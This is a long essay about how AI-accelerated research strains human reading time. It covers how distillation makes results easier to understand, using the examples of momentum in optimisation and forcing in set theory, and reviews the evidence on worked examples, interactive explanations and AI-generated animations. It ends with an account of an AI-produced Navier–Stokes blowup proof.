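Office workers seem to lose more. A survey of 6,000 of them, covered in the Los Angeles Times article *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), found that AI saved each about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning requests. The survey also found that 41% sometimes deliver AI-generated work they say they couldn't explain. One junior software engineer pasted in thousands of lines of AI-generated code before going to bed. Something in it was broken, and a senior colleague already behind on a deadline had to untangle it.

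Timing only the junior engineer would probably have shown only a saving. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) describes a fuller measure, which compares a whole workflow with AI to one without it, following each until somebody uses the output. It shows that some of the time saved on writing is spent on reading instead, or by whoever finds the author's mistake. Lijo cites an estimate from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, that GPT-5 makes experts 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, including the time spent reviewing its output and redoing whatever failed. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

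Self-reported hours may be unreliable. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed they had been 20% faster. The slowdown may not apply to current tools, and METR couldn't reliably repeat the trial in 2026 because developers refused to work without AI. Still, people who misjudged their speed this much in 2025 could be misjudging it now. Both surveys also have links to companies that sell AI. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind led the survey of scientists, and the AI company Glean sponsors the institute behind the survey of office workers.

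In interviews for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), people who work with drug research describe using AI to write search queries, screen abstracts and summarise papers. One said that AI had made searching much faster, but that "the most time-consuming thing is reading the stuff that I find." Others had come across invented publications and inaccurate summaries, so they spent some of the time they had saved checking AI output.

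Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute had a similar experience using Anthropic's research tool Claude Science to write literature reviews. He told Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, that it assembled them far faster than people could and covered many more papers. But it sometimes made mistakes, so researchers had to check the reviews carefully. These are individual accounts, but they fit the idea of a reading budget, since AI speeds up finding and drafting text while people still have to read it.

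In laboratory science, the limit may be experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* tells how the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to the company's AI agent Co-Scientist. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations, ranking his team's unpublished hypothesis first. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the work. A laboratory without those results could have read the list in minutes, but would then have had to test the hypotheses. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Attention is more clearly the limit in mathematics and other theoretical work, where researchers can often check a result without running an experiment.

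### Asking an AI system on demand

Researchers may no longer need to study results in advance, because they can ask an AI system when a question comes up, as many already do. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. They found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

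An AI system can also adapt an explanation to the person asking. At Thurston's 1980 workshop, the topologists and the analysts needed long explanations of different parts of the same proof. A single paper has to serve both groups, but an AI system could let each group skip what it already knows. If this cut the time per reader from ten hours to one, 1,000 readers would need 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. That tenfold cut would be just enough for the research group in the table to keep up with its tenfold rise in results.

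This would be a large improvement, but t would have to keep falling for as long as r keeps rising. On-demand answers also work best for people who know what to ask. A physicist can ask what a particular symbol means, but may not think to ask about a hidden assumption that makes the theorem useless for her problem. She also has to judge the answer. Liao and colleagues found that scientists follow up on about a third of their requests, by asking for clarification, checks or revisions, and do so more often when a task requires more expertise. When they don't follow up, the answer may have been good enough, or they may have accepted it without checking it closely. We can't tell which from message counts, or how much time the scientists saved in understanding a result.

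Private answers also make corrections harder to share. When 1,000 people ask about the same theorem, they get 1,000 explanations, and a reader who finds a mistake corrects only one of them. Cosme Llópez similarly complains that in research groups, each member talks to a separate agent, and whatever they work out is lost to the others when the session ends. With a shared written explanation, one reader's correction helps every later reader, even if an AI system wrote the first draft.

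### Choosing what to leave unread

Researchers had to choose what to read long before AI. Celik and Al-Hashimi offer a useful rule for choosing. They use the term "verification debt" for the checking people still have to do before they can rely on a claim. They argue that an unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, but that debt builds up once someone uses the idea to design an experiment or support another claim. They propose that researchers set "decision gates", points in a project where someone must either check the claims that the next step depends on or openly accept the risk.

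In the reading budget, r would then count only the results that people are about to rely on. If 50 results appear each week and the group plans to use five, its 40 hours are enough again. But the group would have to know which results its work depends on, which becomes harder when AI agents build on each other's output. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map of claims, sources and tests that records who has checked what. AI agents could draft the map, but people would also have to spend reading time confirming it.

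Decision gates protect people from relying on bad results, but they don't help anyone notice good ones that nobody has read. The builders of ScientistTwo, an automated research system, used it to generate 86 papers and had AI reviewers do most of the assessment. Human reviewers read 33, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. If the other 53 contained a valuable idea, finding it depended on the AI reviewers.

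Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that each field decide which kinds of results it can accept on machine checks or AI review, and which it won't build on until a person has understood them. In Liang's model of human effort in AI-assisted work, people need to do least when a task is routine and easy to verify, such as ordinary code that comes with tests, and most when it is new and hard to verify. It might make sense for fields to divide results the same way, leaving the routine ones to machines and saving people's time for the unfamiliar ones.

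But the unfamiliar results also take longest to understand, so strict selection lowers r and raises the average t. If each of the five results the research group selects takes 24 hours instead of eight, the group needs 120 hours a week to study them but still has only 40.

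## What does a person who distils a result do to it?

Choosing what to read can't close a gap like that on its own, so somebody also has to reduce the hours each result takes. *Research Debt* describes better abstractions, notation and pictures as improved "user interfaces for ideas". A distiller has at least eight ways to build one:

| Operation | Starting point | What changes | How it can fail |
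|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one idea that carries the result | A full proof in which every step looks equally important | The idea comes first and the other steps support it | The idea is a slogan, and nobody can rebuild the proof from it |
| Choose better definitions and notation | The discoverer's own terms and symbols | Long expressions shrink and patterns show | Readers who know the old symbols misread the new ones |
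| Work the simplest non-trivial case in full | A general theorem | Readers can check every step with numbers | The case is so simple that the difficulty disappears |
| Remove generality and restore it later | A theorem with all its conditions | Readers have less to keep track of at once | The argument doesn't survive when the generality returns |
| Reorder so that each step has a motive | A proof in logical order | Each definition solves a problem the reader has already met | Readers lose track of which step depends on which |
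| Mark the hard step | A proof that gives every step the same space | Readers know where to spend their time | The distiller marks the step and then skips it |
| Link to what readers already know | An unfamiliar object | Readers borrow intuition from a familiar one | They borrow false expectations too |
| Report failed attempts | A finished proof with no trace of them | Readers see why the proof needs its complications | Readers spend time on mistakes they would never have made |

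As with Perelman's proof, the reworked version may be longer than the original. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, needed about 180 pages for a readable version of one part of OpenAI's 166-page manuscript. The reworked version may also be no simpler, even after someone has found the proof's central idea. For *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a paper about fluid equations, the mathematicians had Claude identify the key elements of an earlier proof. One version Claude then wrote was too complicated, and they simplified it using many ideas of their own.

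### Momentum from start to finish

Gradient descent is a method for finding the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. It can be very slow. In 1964 Boris Polyak proposed a faster version, called momentum, in which each step also depends on the earlier ones. People usually explain it by comparing gradient descent to a man walking down a hill and momentum to a heavy ball rolling down it. Goh (2017), in the *Distill* article *Why Momentum Really Works*, accepts this comparison but finds that it leaves many important behaviours unexplained, including how much faster momentum is than gradient descent.

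Gradient descent follows the rule

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ)

Here wₖ is the position after k steps, ∇f(wₖ) is the gradient, which measures the slope there, and α sets the step size. Momentum uses two lines:

zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

The new quantity z is a running total of past gradients. The number β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old gradients fade from it, and setting β to 0 gives gradient descent again. Other authors write the same method in one line by adding β(wₖ − wₖ₋₁) to the gradient descent rule. Goh gives the accumulated motion its own symbol so he can later treat it as a velocity.

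He then removes generality by studying only quadratic functions, f(w) = ½wᵀAw − bᵀw. With two variables, the graph of such a function is a bowl. The matrix A describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction, which is the same everywhere. The main idea is that the bowl may be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, so a step short enough to be safe in the steep direction makes little progress in the flat one.

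The coordinates of w usually mix these directions together, so Goh changes them. He measures the distance from the minimum m along the eigenvectors of A, the directions in which the curvatures act independently. If the columns of Q are those directions, the new coordinates are x = Qᵀ(w − m). The gradient of the quadratic is A(w − m), so in a direction with curvature λ, the error e follows the rule

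eₖ₊₁ = (1 − αλ)eₖ

Here again, better notation simplifies the problem, turning one problem with a million variables into a million separate problems with one variable each. It helps more here than anywhere else in the article.

It also makes a small case easy to work in full. Suppose the flattest direction has curvature 0.01 and the steepest has curvature 1. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number κ, here 100. With α = 1, the steep error vanishes in one step, but the flat error shrinks by only 1% a step. A larger α helps the flat direction until the steep one starts to overshoot, and at α = 2 the steep error just changes sign forever. The best compromise is for both errors to shrink equally fast, which happens at α = 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 1.98. Each step then multiplies the size of both errors by

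(κ − 1)/(κ + 1) = 99/101

Cutting the error a millionfold takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(101/99) steps, or about 690.

Gradient descent is a special case of momentum, so a mathematician who wanted to save space would analyse momentum once and set β to 0. Goh reverses that order. By the time his readers reach momentum, they have already used the change of basis and know what problem it solves. The same change of basis turns momentum into separate problems too, although each direction now has a velocity as well as an error. Eliminating the velocity leaves

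eₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − αλ)eₖ − βeₖ₋₁

The solutions combine powers σᵏ, where σ is a root of

σ² − (1 + β − αλ)σ + β = 0

The error shrinks at the rate of the larger root. Finding the α and β that make it as small as possible in every direction at once is the hard step. Goh marks it as "a more complicated affair", states the answer and puts the condition behind it in a footnote. An interested reader can fill in most of the gap as follows:

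1. The two roots multiply to β, so the larger one can't be smaller in size than √β.
2. Both have size √β exactly when αλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)².
3. A smaller β means faster convergence but also a narrower range. The best choice is the smallest β for which every curvature still fits, with the flattest direction at the bottom of the range and the steepest at the top.
4. Dividing the top of the range by the bottom then gives κ, so (1 + √β)/(1 − √β) = √κ.

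Solving for √β gives the best rate:

√β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

The third step assumes that a smaller β, which would leave some curvature outside the range, can't do better. Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) confirm this in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, showing that the best achievable rate improves as β increases towards that value. For κ = 100 the rate is 9/11, so a millionfold reduction takes about 69 steps instead of 690.

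The algebra shows that a square root appears but does little to explain why. To explain it, Goh compares momentum to a weight on a spring. With too little friction the weight keeps bouncing, and with too much it returns to rest slowly. When the friction is right for one direction, momentum multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − √(αλ) at each step, while gradient descent would multiply it by 1 − αλ. If αλ is 0.01, momentum multiplies the error by 0.9 and gradient descent by 0.99.

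Goh limits the comparison with a weight on a spring to small α. The comparison fails at the best settings for κ = 100, where αλ is about 3.3 in the steepest direction. If the method starts with no velocity, the error in that direction changes sign at every step and grows to 3.7 times its original size before it starts to shrink. A real weight released from rest on a spring with friction never swings further out than where it started.

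Readers who have seen how many steps momentum saves may wonder whether a cleverer method could save more. Goh answers with another simple example, a chain of numbers in which each part of the gradient depends only on neighbouring numbers. A method that starts with every number at zero can change only the first k numbers in k steps, however it uses past gradients. The error in the numbers it hasn't yet changed is multiplied by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) at each step, so no method of this type can converge faster than momentum on the chain.

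Small cases also help catch mistakes. In one footnote, Goh gives the rate for complex roots as 2√β, but it should be √β. With the numbers above, 2√β is about 1.64, and a rate above 1 would mean that the error grows at every step.

### Restoring the generality

The figure of 69 steps depends on two simplifications. The first is that it describes the long run, as Goh notes about his optimal settings. At those settings the two roots coincide in the flattest and steepest directions, which adds a factor that grows with the number of steps. If the method starts with no velocity, reducing the error a millionfold takes 83 steps when the error is all in the flattest direction and 95 when it is all in the steepest, which is still far fewer than without momentum.

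The second simplification, the restriction to quadratics, matters much more. The natural generalisation is to functions whose curvature can vary from place to place but stays between the same two limits. Gradient descent keeps its rate of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) on all of them, but momentum does not keep its own rate. Goujaud and colleagues proved that for any fixed α and β, either momentum has no square-root advantage even on quadratics, or it never converges on some function in the larger class. Their functions had two variables. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues, 2026) showed that the advantage also disappears for functions of one variable.

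*Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč, 2026) reports that Goh's settings converge on every function in the class only if κ is below 9 + 4√5, or about 17.9. For κ = 100, *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Hernanz, 2026) gives a one-variable function on which momentum, starting from rest, visits roughly 1, 0, −1, −0.49 and 1, then repeats this sequence forever. Someone who remembered only "69 steps when κ is 100" would wrongly expect momentum to converge on this function.

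Other settings help, but not enough to recover the original speed. Hernanz's lower bound implies that at κ = 100, every choice of α and β needs at least 165 steps for a millionfold reduction on some function of two variables. As κ grows, the best choice becomes about four times as fast as gradient descent, while the advantage on quadratics keeps growing with √κ. A related method by Yurii Nesterov, which measures the slope slightly ahead of the current position, keeps a square-root advantage on the whole class.

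Goh's explanation does not extend to these functions because of its change of basis. The directions that separate the problem are the same at every step in a quadratic bowl, but in general they can change from point to point. Goujaud and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues claimed a fast rate for momentum but implicitly assumed that one set of directions would work throughout. They thought the proof was still valid in one dimension, where there is only one direction, but Hernanz reports that they later found an incorrect inequality there too.

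Comparing these papers also shows how notation can mislead readers. Goujaud and colleagues define κ as the smallest curvature divided by the largest, the inverse of Goh's κ. Both conventions are reasonable, but a reader who puts κ = 100 into the wrong paper's formulas gets a meaningless result. Hernanz includes a remark that converts between the two.

Goh was fairly careful. He wrote that the quadratic model reproduces momentum's "local dynamics", and momentum can indeed reach the fast rate close to a minimum where the curvature varies smoothly. He also mentioned in a footnote that "very specific counterexamples" exist. Six years later, Goujaud and colleagues showed that no choice of α and β avoids the problem. A distiller writing the article today should move Goh's warning into the main text.

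### Open exposition problems

Momentum has a special case that specialists can solve exactly and beginners can follow, but not every result has one. In *A beginner's guide to forcing*, Chow (2007) introduces the term "open exposition problem" for a subject that nobody has yet made completely clear. A solution would motivate every step, and ideally students would feel that they could have found the results themselves. Chow takes this standard from the mathematician Donald Newman, who called a proof "natural" if it contained no ad hoc constructions or "brilliancies".

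Chow's example is forcing, the technique Paul Cohen used in 1963 to show that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove the continuum hypothesis, assuming the axioms don't contradict each other. The hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. More than 40 years after Cohen's proof, textbooks gave complete proofs that readers could check and use, but Chow thought readers still came away with the impression that only a genius could have found them.

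Chow opens with the central idea and links it to algebra. To show that the axioms for groups don't imply xy = yx, a mathematician only has to find a group where it fails. Similarly, Cohen needed a collection of sets, called a model, that satisfies the axioms of set theory but violates the continuum hypothesis. He started with a model M and added a missing set to it, much as an algebraist adds a new symbol X to a number system to get polynomials. Chow writes membership in a model as R instead of the usual ∈, because readers might assume too much about a familiar symbol.

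Chow also explains why the obvious approach, adding any set that M lacks, fails. A badly chosen set could encode information about the size of M, and adding it would create a kind of self-referential paradox. The new set must therefore be "generic", meaning roughly that it contains no special information about M. Chow explains the problem before he defines the term, so readers already know what the definition has to prevent.

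Chow also presents the ideas out of historical order. He builds the proof on Boolean-valued models, which other mathematicians developed from 1965 onward and in which a statement can be partly true. He defines forcing itself only after sketching the proof, and by then the definition fits on one line.

Chow calls genericity the weakest part of his account because its precise definition "appears to come out of nowhere". While revising the account, he asked a mailing list for help. *Motivating the concept of a generic filter* (Sulzberger, 2007) quotes his standard that a well-motivated definition should let someone who doesn't have the concept see why anyone would want it. Another message in the thread shows Chow asking what a reader could predict from an analogy a correspondent had offered. That question is a good test of any link to familiar ideas, including Goh's spring.

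Johnson (2007), in *Foundations for abstract forcing*, tries to make forcing clearer by generalizing it and removing details specific to set theory. *What's difficult about forcing?* mainly points out the hard steps and refers readers elsewhere for the intuition. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022) recommends Chow's guide as a possible starting point, but its author found that a short book by Nik Weaver "made everything clear". An exposition problem may therefore be solved for some readers but not others, and Chow offers no way to decide when a field should consider it solved.

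### When simplification becomes distortion

In the finished version of his guide, Chow admits that he has "swept under the rug" a check that adding the new set doesn't change which infinite sizes count as different. He explains what could go wrong, states that it doesn't in this case and refers readers to textbooks for the proof. This omission is harmless because readers miss some of the argument but don't come away believing anything false. An earlier version contained another omission that was harmful.

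In an earlier draft, Chow left out one word, the condition that M is "countable", meaning that its members can be listed one after another. The proof constructs a generic set by working through a list, and without the condition a generic set may not exist. A beginner would have had no way of knowing that anything was missing. Two readers noticed, and Chow called it "a serious oversight from an expository point of view" in a message to the mailing list.

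An expositor can therefore leave out much of the proof, as long as readers know that it is missing and where to find it. An expositor can safely leave out a condition only if the statement is still true without it. One practical test is to ask what a reader would predict from the explanation alone. Readers of Chow's finished guide may be unable to prove that the infinite sizes stay different, but they would predict it correctly. Readers told that momentum takes 69 steps when κ is 100, without any mention of quadratics, would make a wrong prediction about Hernanz's function.

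The condition under which a claim holds should also be in the same sentence as the claim, because people repeat claims without their footnotes. This adds only a few words, as in "On a quadratic with κ = 100, momentum with the best settings eventually reduces the error about ten times as fast as gradient descent."

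## Which pictures, examples and interactive tools help people understand?

Psychologists have tested many of a distiller's tools on students, usually by teaching the same material in two ways and comparing test scores. They often report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that the average student in the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

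### Examples, pictures and animations

A worked example is a problem with every step of its solution written out. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students given worked examples paired with similar problems did better than students given only problems to solve. Education researchers Likourezos and Kalyuga attribute such results to the limits of working memory, because a beginner who has to search for the next step has little attention left for learning the method. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, published in 2023, combined 55 studies from primary school to university and found an average effect size of 0.48.

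Two experiments in *The worked-example effect* addressed the objection that students who only solved problems may have had too little help. They used a computer tutor that already guided students through problems. One version also included worked examples that left more and more steps for the student to fill in. Students using that version needed less time to reach a similar level of skill and understanding.

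The benefit of extra guidance shrinks as students learn more, and eventually the guidance can hold them back. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already has a method still has to read the explanation and reconcile it with what she knows. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes an analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 people. Beginners generally learned more with more guidance, and advanced students learned more with less.

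There is also fairly good evidence that people learn more from words and pictures together than from words alone, as the psychologist Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning predicts. In a 1980 experiment, children remembered more of a story if they saw relevant pictures while listening (cited by Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) in *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*). *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (2026) compared three AI systems in a study of 124 people. Those whose system combined text and pictures scored 0.69 points higher on the final test than those whose system used only text. Which of the three systems people used explained about 7% of the variation in scores.

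The case for animating pictures is less clear. *Manim for STEM Education* (2025), a guide to a programming library for mathematical animations, claims that animations teach better than still graphics. But Barbara Tversky, Julie Morrison and Mireille Bétrancourt reviewed the research in 2002 and found that many of the comparisons were unfair, because the animations often showed steps that the still diagrams left out or let students interact with them. Viewers may also miss something as an animation plays, whereas they can study two still diagrams side by side for as long as they like. The guide mentions a 2024 study in which most students said that animations had significantly improved their understanding, but students' impressions are weaker evidence than test results.

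### Built-in recall

Readers who understand a definition may forget it before they need it. Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen tried to prevent this in *Quantum Country*, an online introduction to quantum computing. They put questions throughout the text, and readers answer them again in review sessions at increasing intervals. Psychologists have good evidence that answering questions improves memory, with average effect sizes between about 0.5 and 0.9 in several meta-analyses.

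Matuschak has tested whether the reviews help *Quantum Country*'s own readers. In 2019 he removed eight questions from some readers' reviews for two weeks (*2019 Quantum Country efficacy experiment*). Their accuracy on those questions fell by 4 percentage points, while it rose by 7 among readers who kept reviewing them. In 2020 he withheld nine questions for a month. Most readers in the control group still answered all nine correctly, but most of those who did not review them forgot at least three. He cautions in *Without review, most Quantum Country readers forget at least a third* that most readers in the no-review group had already forgotten at least three after five days. The experiment therefore seems to have measured the benefit of practice more than gradual forgetting.

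In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, Matuschak claims strong evidence that people who complete the reviews remember the material, but only "emerging" evidence that they would remember much less without them. He has no evidence yet for subjects other than quantum computing. In *What’s the big-picture impact of the mnemonic medium on readers?*, he notes that most readers came out of curiosity and not because they had a serious use for quantum computing. It is therefore hard to know whether better recall would help someone do research.

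AI systems can now write practice questions. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), students in data science courses who practised on AI-written questions answered 89% of a quiz correctly, compared with 73% in the control group. The study did not measure long-term retention.

### Explorable explanations

In 2011 the designer Bret Victor proposed "explorable explanations", documents that contain a working model so readers can change its assumptions and see what happens. *Why Momentum Really Works*, for example, has sliders for the step size and momentum. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) write in *Explorable Proofs* that Victor would like to bypass conventional mathematical notation entirely.

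Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and others reviewed interactive articles in 2020, drawing on more than sixty of them. Hohman told Storybench that their techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". However, the review relied mostly on studies of individual techniques, such as quizzes and simulations, because few people had tested whole articles. The New York Times had reported that only a fraction of its readers used the interactive parts, and suggested that designers move away from them. *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles* (Conlen, Kale and Heer, 2019) reports data from more than 50,000 reading sessions on three articles. These data can show which controls readers use, but not what readers learn.

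Interactive articles also take a lot of work. Making one is closer to building a website than to writing a blog post, and changes in web technology can break it within a few years. In Olah and Carter's formula, the author's effort a is high, and the reader's effort b falls only for those who use the controls.

Even a popular tool may not help people understand. Lara Alcock and Nicola Wilkinson made "e-Proofs", videos that visually link each statement in a proof to the statements it depends on. Students liked them, but Kambhamettu and colleagues report that researchers found no improvement in comprehension.

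### AI-generated animations and interactive pages

AI systems could make this kind of explanation much easier to produce. *TheoremExplainAgent* (Ku, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a theorem's name and short description into a narrated video. One AI agent plans the scenes and another writes code for Manim, the animation library that the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown made popular. If the code fails, the second agent reads the error message and tries again, for up to five attempts. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the system produced complete videos for 93.8% of 240 theorems.

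Other AI models then scored the videos from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including accuracy and layout. The o3-mini videos averaged 0.77, the same as ten videos made by people. But the AI scores for accuracy and depth had a correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the videos identically. For the relevance of the pictures, the correlation was 0.72. The AI scores are therefore fairly good evidence that a picture was relevant, but weak evidence that an explanation was correct. Ku and colleagues didn't test whether anyone learned from the videos.

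Several later systems have the same gap in their evidence:

- *Manimator* (2025) turns research papers into animations. Its evaluation relied mainly on the same five AI-scored qualities, with human ratings of similar qualities.
- *ManiBench* (2026) also checks whether an animation includes the elements a lesson needs. The best model produced working animations for 8 of 12 problems, and average coverage of those elements was only 0.18.
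- *ManimCode* (2026), from November, trains a model to revise its own animation code. Its visual quality score is an average over the videos that rendered successfully, so failed videos don't lower it.
- *PaperVoyager* (2026) identifies the main mechanisms in a paper, plans controls for them and builds an interactive page. Its benchmark uses expert-built pages for 19 papers as the standard, but a page could resemble an expert's without teaching anyone anything.

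A few experiments did measure learning. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested interactive proofs, and Heldreth and colleagues tested Learn Your Way, a Google system that rewrites textbook chapters. *SLATE* (2026) tested AI-generated slides for language lessons, and *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) describes an experiment with teaching videos.

| Source | People | Comparison | Test results |
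|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 16 | Interactive proof or written proof with a chatbot | 2.59 or 1.67 out of 3 |
| Heldreth and colleagues | 60 | Learn Your Way or a PDF of the chapter | 9.2 or 8.2 out of 12 the same day, 4.7 or 4.0 out of 6 after three to seven days |
| *SLATE* | 30 | Slides from three AI models | Changes of +15.6, +11.8 and −2.7 percentage points |
| *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* | 447 | AI-made or human-made videos | Equivalent |

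Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool is the closest of these to research mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a Lean version of a proof that follows the written one, and GPT-5.1 links the two. The reader can then choose a number and see each step worked out with it. One theorem in the experiment is that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. For n = 1, the outer factors multiply to 4 and the inner ones to 6, and 4 × 6 + 1 = 25, or 5². A reader who tries other numbers can see that the inner product is always 2 more than the outer one. If the outer product is p, the expression is p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)².

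The participants, all computer science students, studied one pair of theorems with the tool and another with a chatbot. They tried about 11 examples on average with the tool, but asked the chatbot fewer than three questions. They answered comprehension questions better after using the tool, and an instructor usually preferred their descriptions of the proofs. They were no better at putting the steps of a proof in order. The students had only 15 minutes for each pair, and nobody tested them again later.

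The approach may be harder to apply to research papers, because a Lean proof can follow a different argument from the written one. When Kambhamettu and colleagues tried another theorem, the written proof factored n² − 1 into (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1. Both arguments work, but a reader who explores the Lean proof might not understand the written one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and code had the same mismatch on a much larger scale.

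The Google experiment is larger and includes a delayed test, but its results are hard to interpret. The reported averages imply effect sizes of about 0.5 on both tests. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided statistical tests, which only look for a benefit, and got p-values of about 0.03. The usual two-sided tests would roughly double those values, putting them just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Students using Learn Your Way also spent an average of 31 minutes on the chapter, compared with 22 for the others, though the researchers found no clear link between study time and scores. The Learn Your Way students all answered quizzes as they read, which could explain the benefit even if the pictures and audio contributed nothing. Google's technical report, *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), leaves open which component helped most.

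The *SLATE* results suggest that the quality of AI-generated material matters a lot, although each set of slides had only ten learners. People's scores rose after studying slides by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell slightly after slides by Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI model playing a student ranked the three sets in the same order as the human results. If this held up, it would make testing much cheaper, but a random ranking of three sets would match one time in six.

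In the video experiment, students learned equally well from both kinds of video but liked the human-made ones slightly more. Someone judging the videos only by their appeal would have wrongly concluded that the human-made ones taught better.

### From students to researchers

Most of this research tests students on settled material. Worked examples should also help researchers reading outside their specialty, who are in a similar position. The topologists at Thurston's workshop, for example, struggled with the analysis. But worked examples may slow down specialists. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* notes that even experienced technical trainees can learn less than expected from some kinds of instruction. It makes sense to put the examples where specialists can skip them.

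Unlike many students, mathematicians also tend to test a claim on examples without being told to. Part of the benefit of Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool may come from getting students to do the same. The tool could still save a mathematician time on calculations, but it might improve her understanding much less than a student's.

Besides answering questions about a result, researchers need to notice when it doesn't apply and adapt it to new problems. But an interactive model only covers the cases its author included. A model of momentum on quadratic functions, for example, can't show a reader that the method may fail on other functions.

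Time also matters more for researchers. The students using Learn Your Way spent about 40% longer on the chapter. If an explanation had the same effect on the research group with 40 reading hours a week, it would get through three or four results instead of five. The extra time might be worthwhile for a result that everyone in the group will build on, but not for one they only need to cite. Spaced recall also takes extra time, so it suits notation and definitions that a researcher will use for years better than a proof that somebody may replace next month.

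Interactive explanations of new research are the most speculative case. AI makes them easy enough to try, but somebody still has to check them. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers may trust a wrong calculation more because the tool is backed by a formal proof.

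## What happened when AI proofs outran their readers in 2026?

On 8 September 2026, three weeks after Tao's essay on proof abundance, OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Its researchers had started a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They asked some groups of AI agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to find a case where smoothness breaks down, and they passed useful ideas between groups. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

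The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Tao would like authors to describe their false starts, and a record this long does not replace such a description.

### What the proof claims

The Navier–Stokes equations are

∂ₜu + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force can take a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time, while the total kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time.

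The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem has four versions, and settling any one counts as a solution. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D require finding a breakdown, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's theorem settles C and D but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Scientific American concluded that the problem as written was solved, but that some mathematicians might call the force a loophole. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

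Allowing a force makes the equations easy to satisfy. A mathematician can pick any incompressible flow that speeds up forever, calculate the left-hand side and call the result the force, f. But f will usually become infinite along with the flow, so it won't be smooth. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without bound but cancel so closely that their sum stays smooth.

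OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the sizes in its core follow these rules, up to constant factors:

- **Radius:** τ^(1/2)
- **Height:** τ^(1/2 − h)
- **Speed:** τ^(−1/2 − h)
- **Kinetic energy:** τ^(1/2 − 3h)

Here h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The energy rule comes from multiplying the square of the speed by the volume. With h = 0.005, each time τ falls by a factor of a million, the speed rises about 1,070-fold, but the core shrinks so much that its energy falls about 800-fold.

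OpenAI's announcement compares the vortex to spaghetti because it gets longer relative to its width. This is true in the limit but doesn't convey how slowly it happens. The ratio of height to radius grows like τ^(−h), so τ has to shrink by a factor of more than 10³⁰ before the ratio doubles. The manuscript is more careful, with a caption explaining that its drawing exaggerates the difference.

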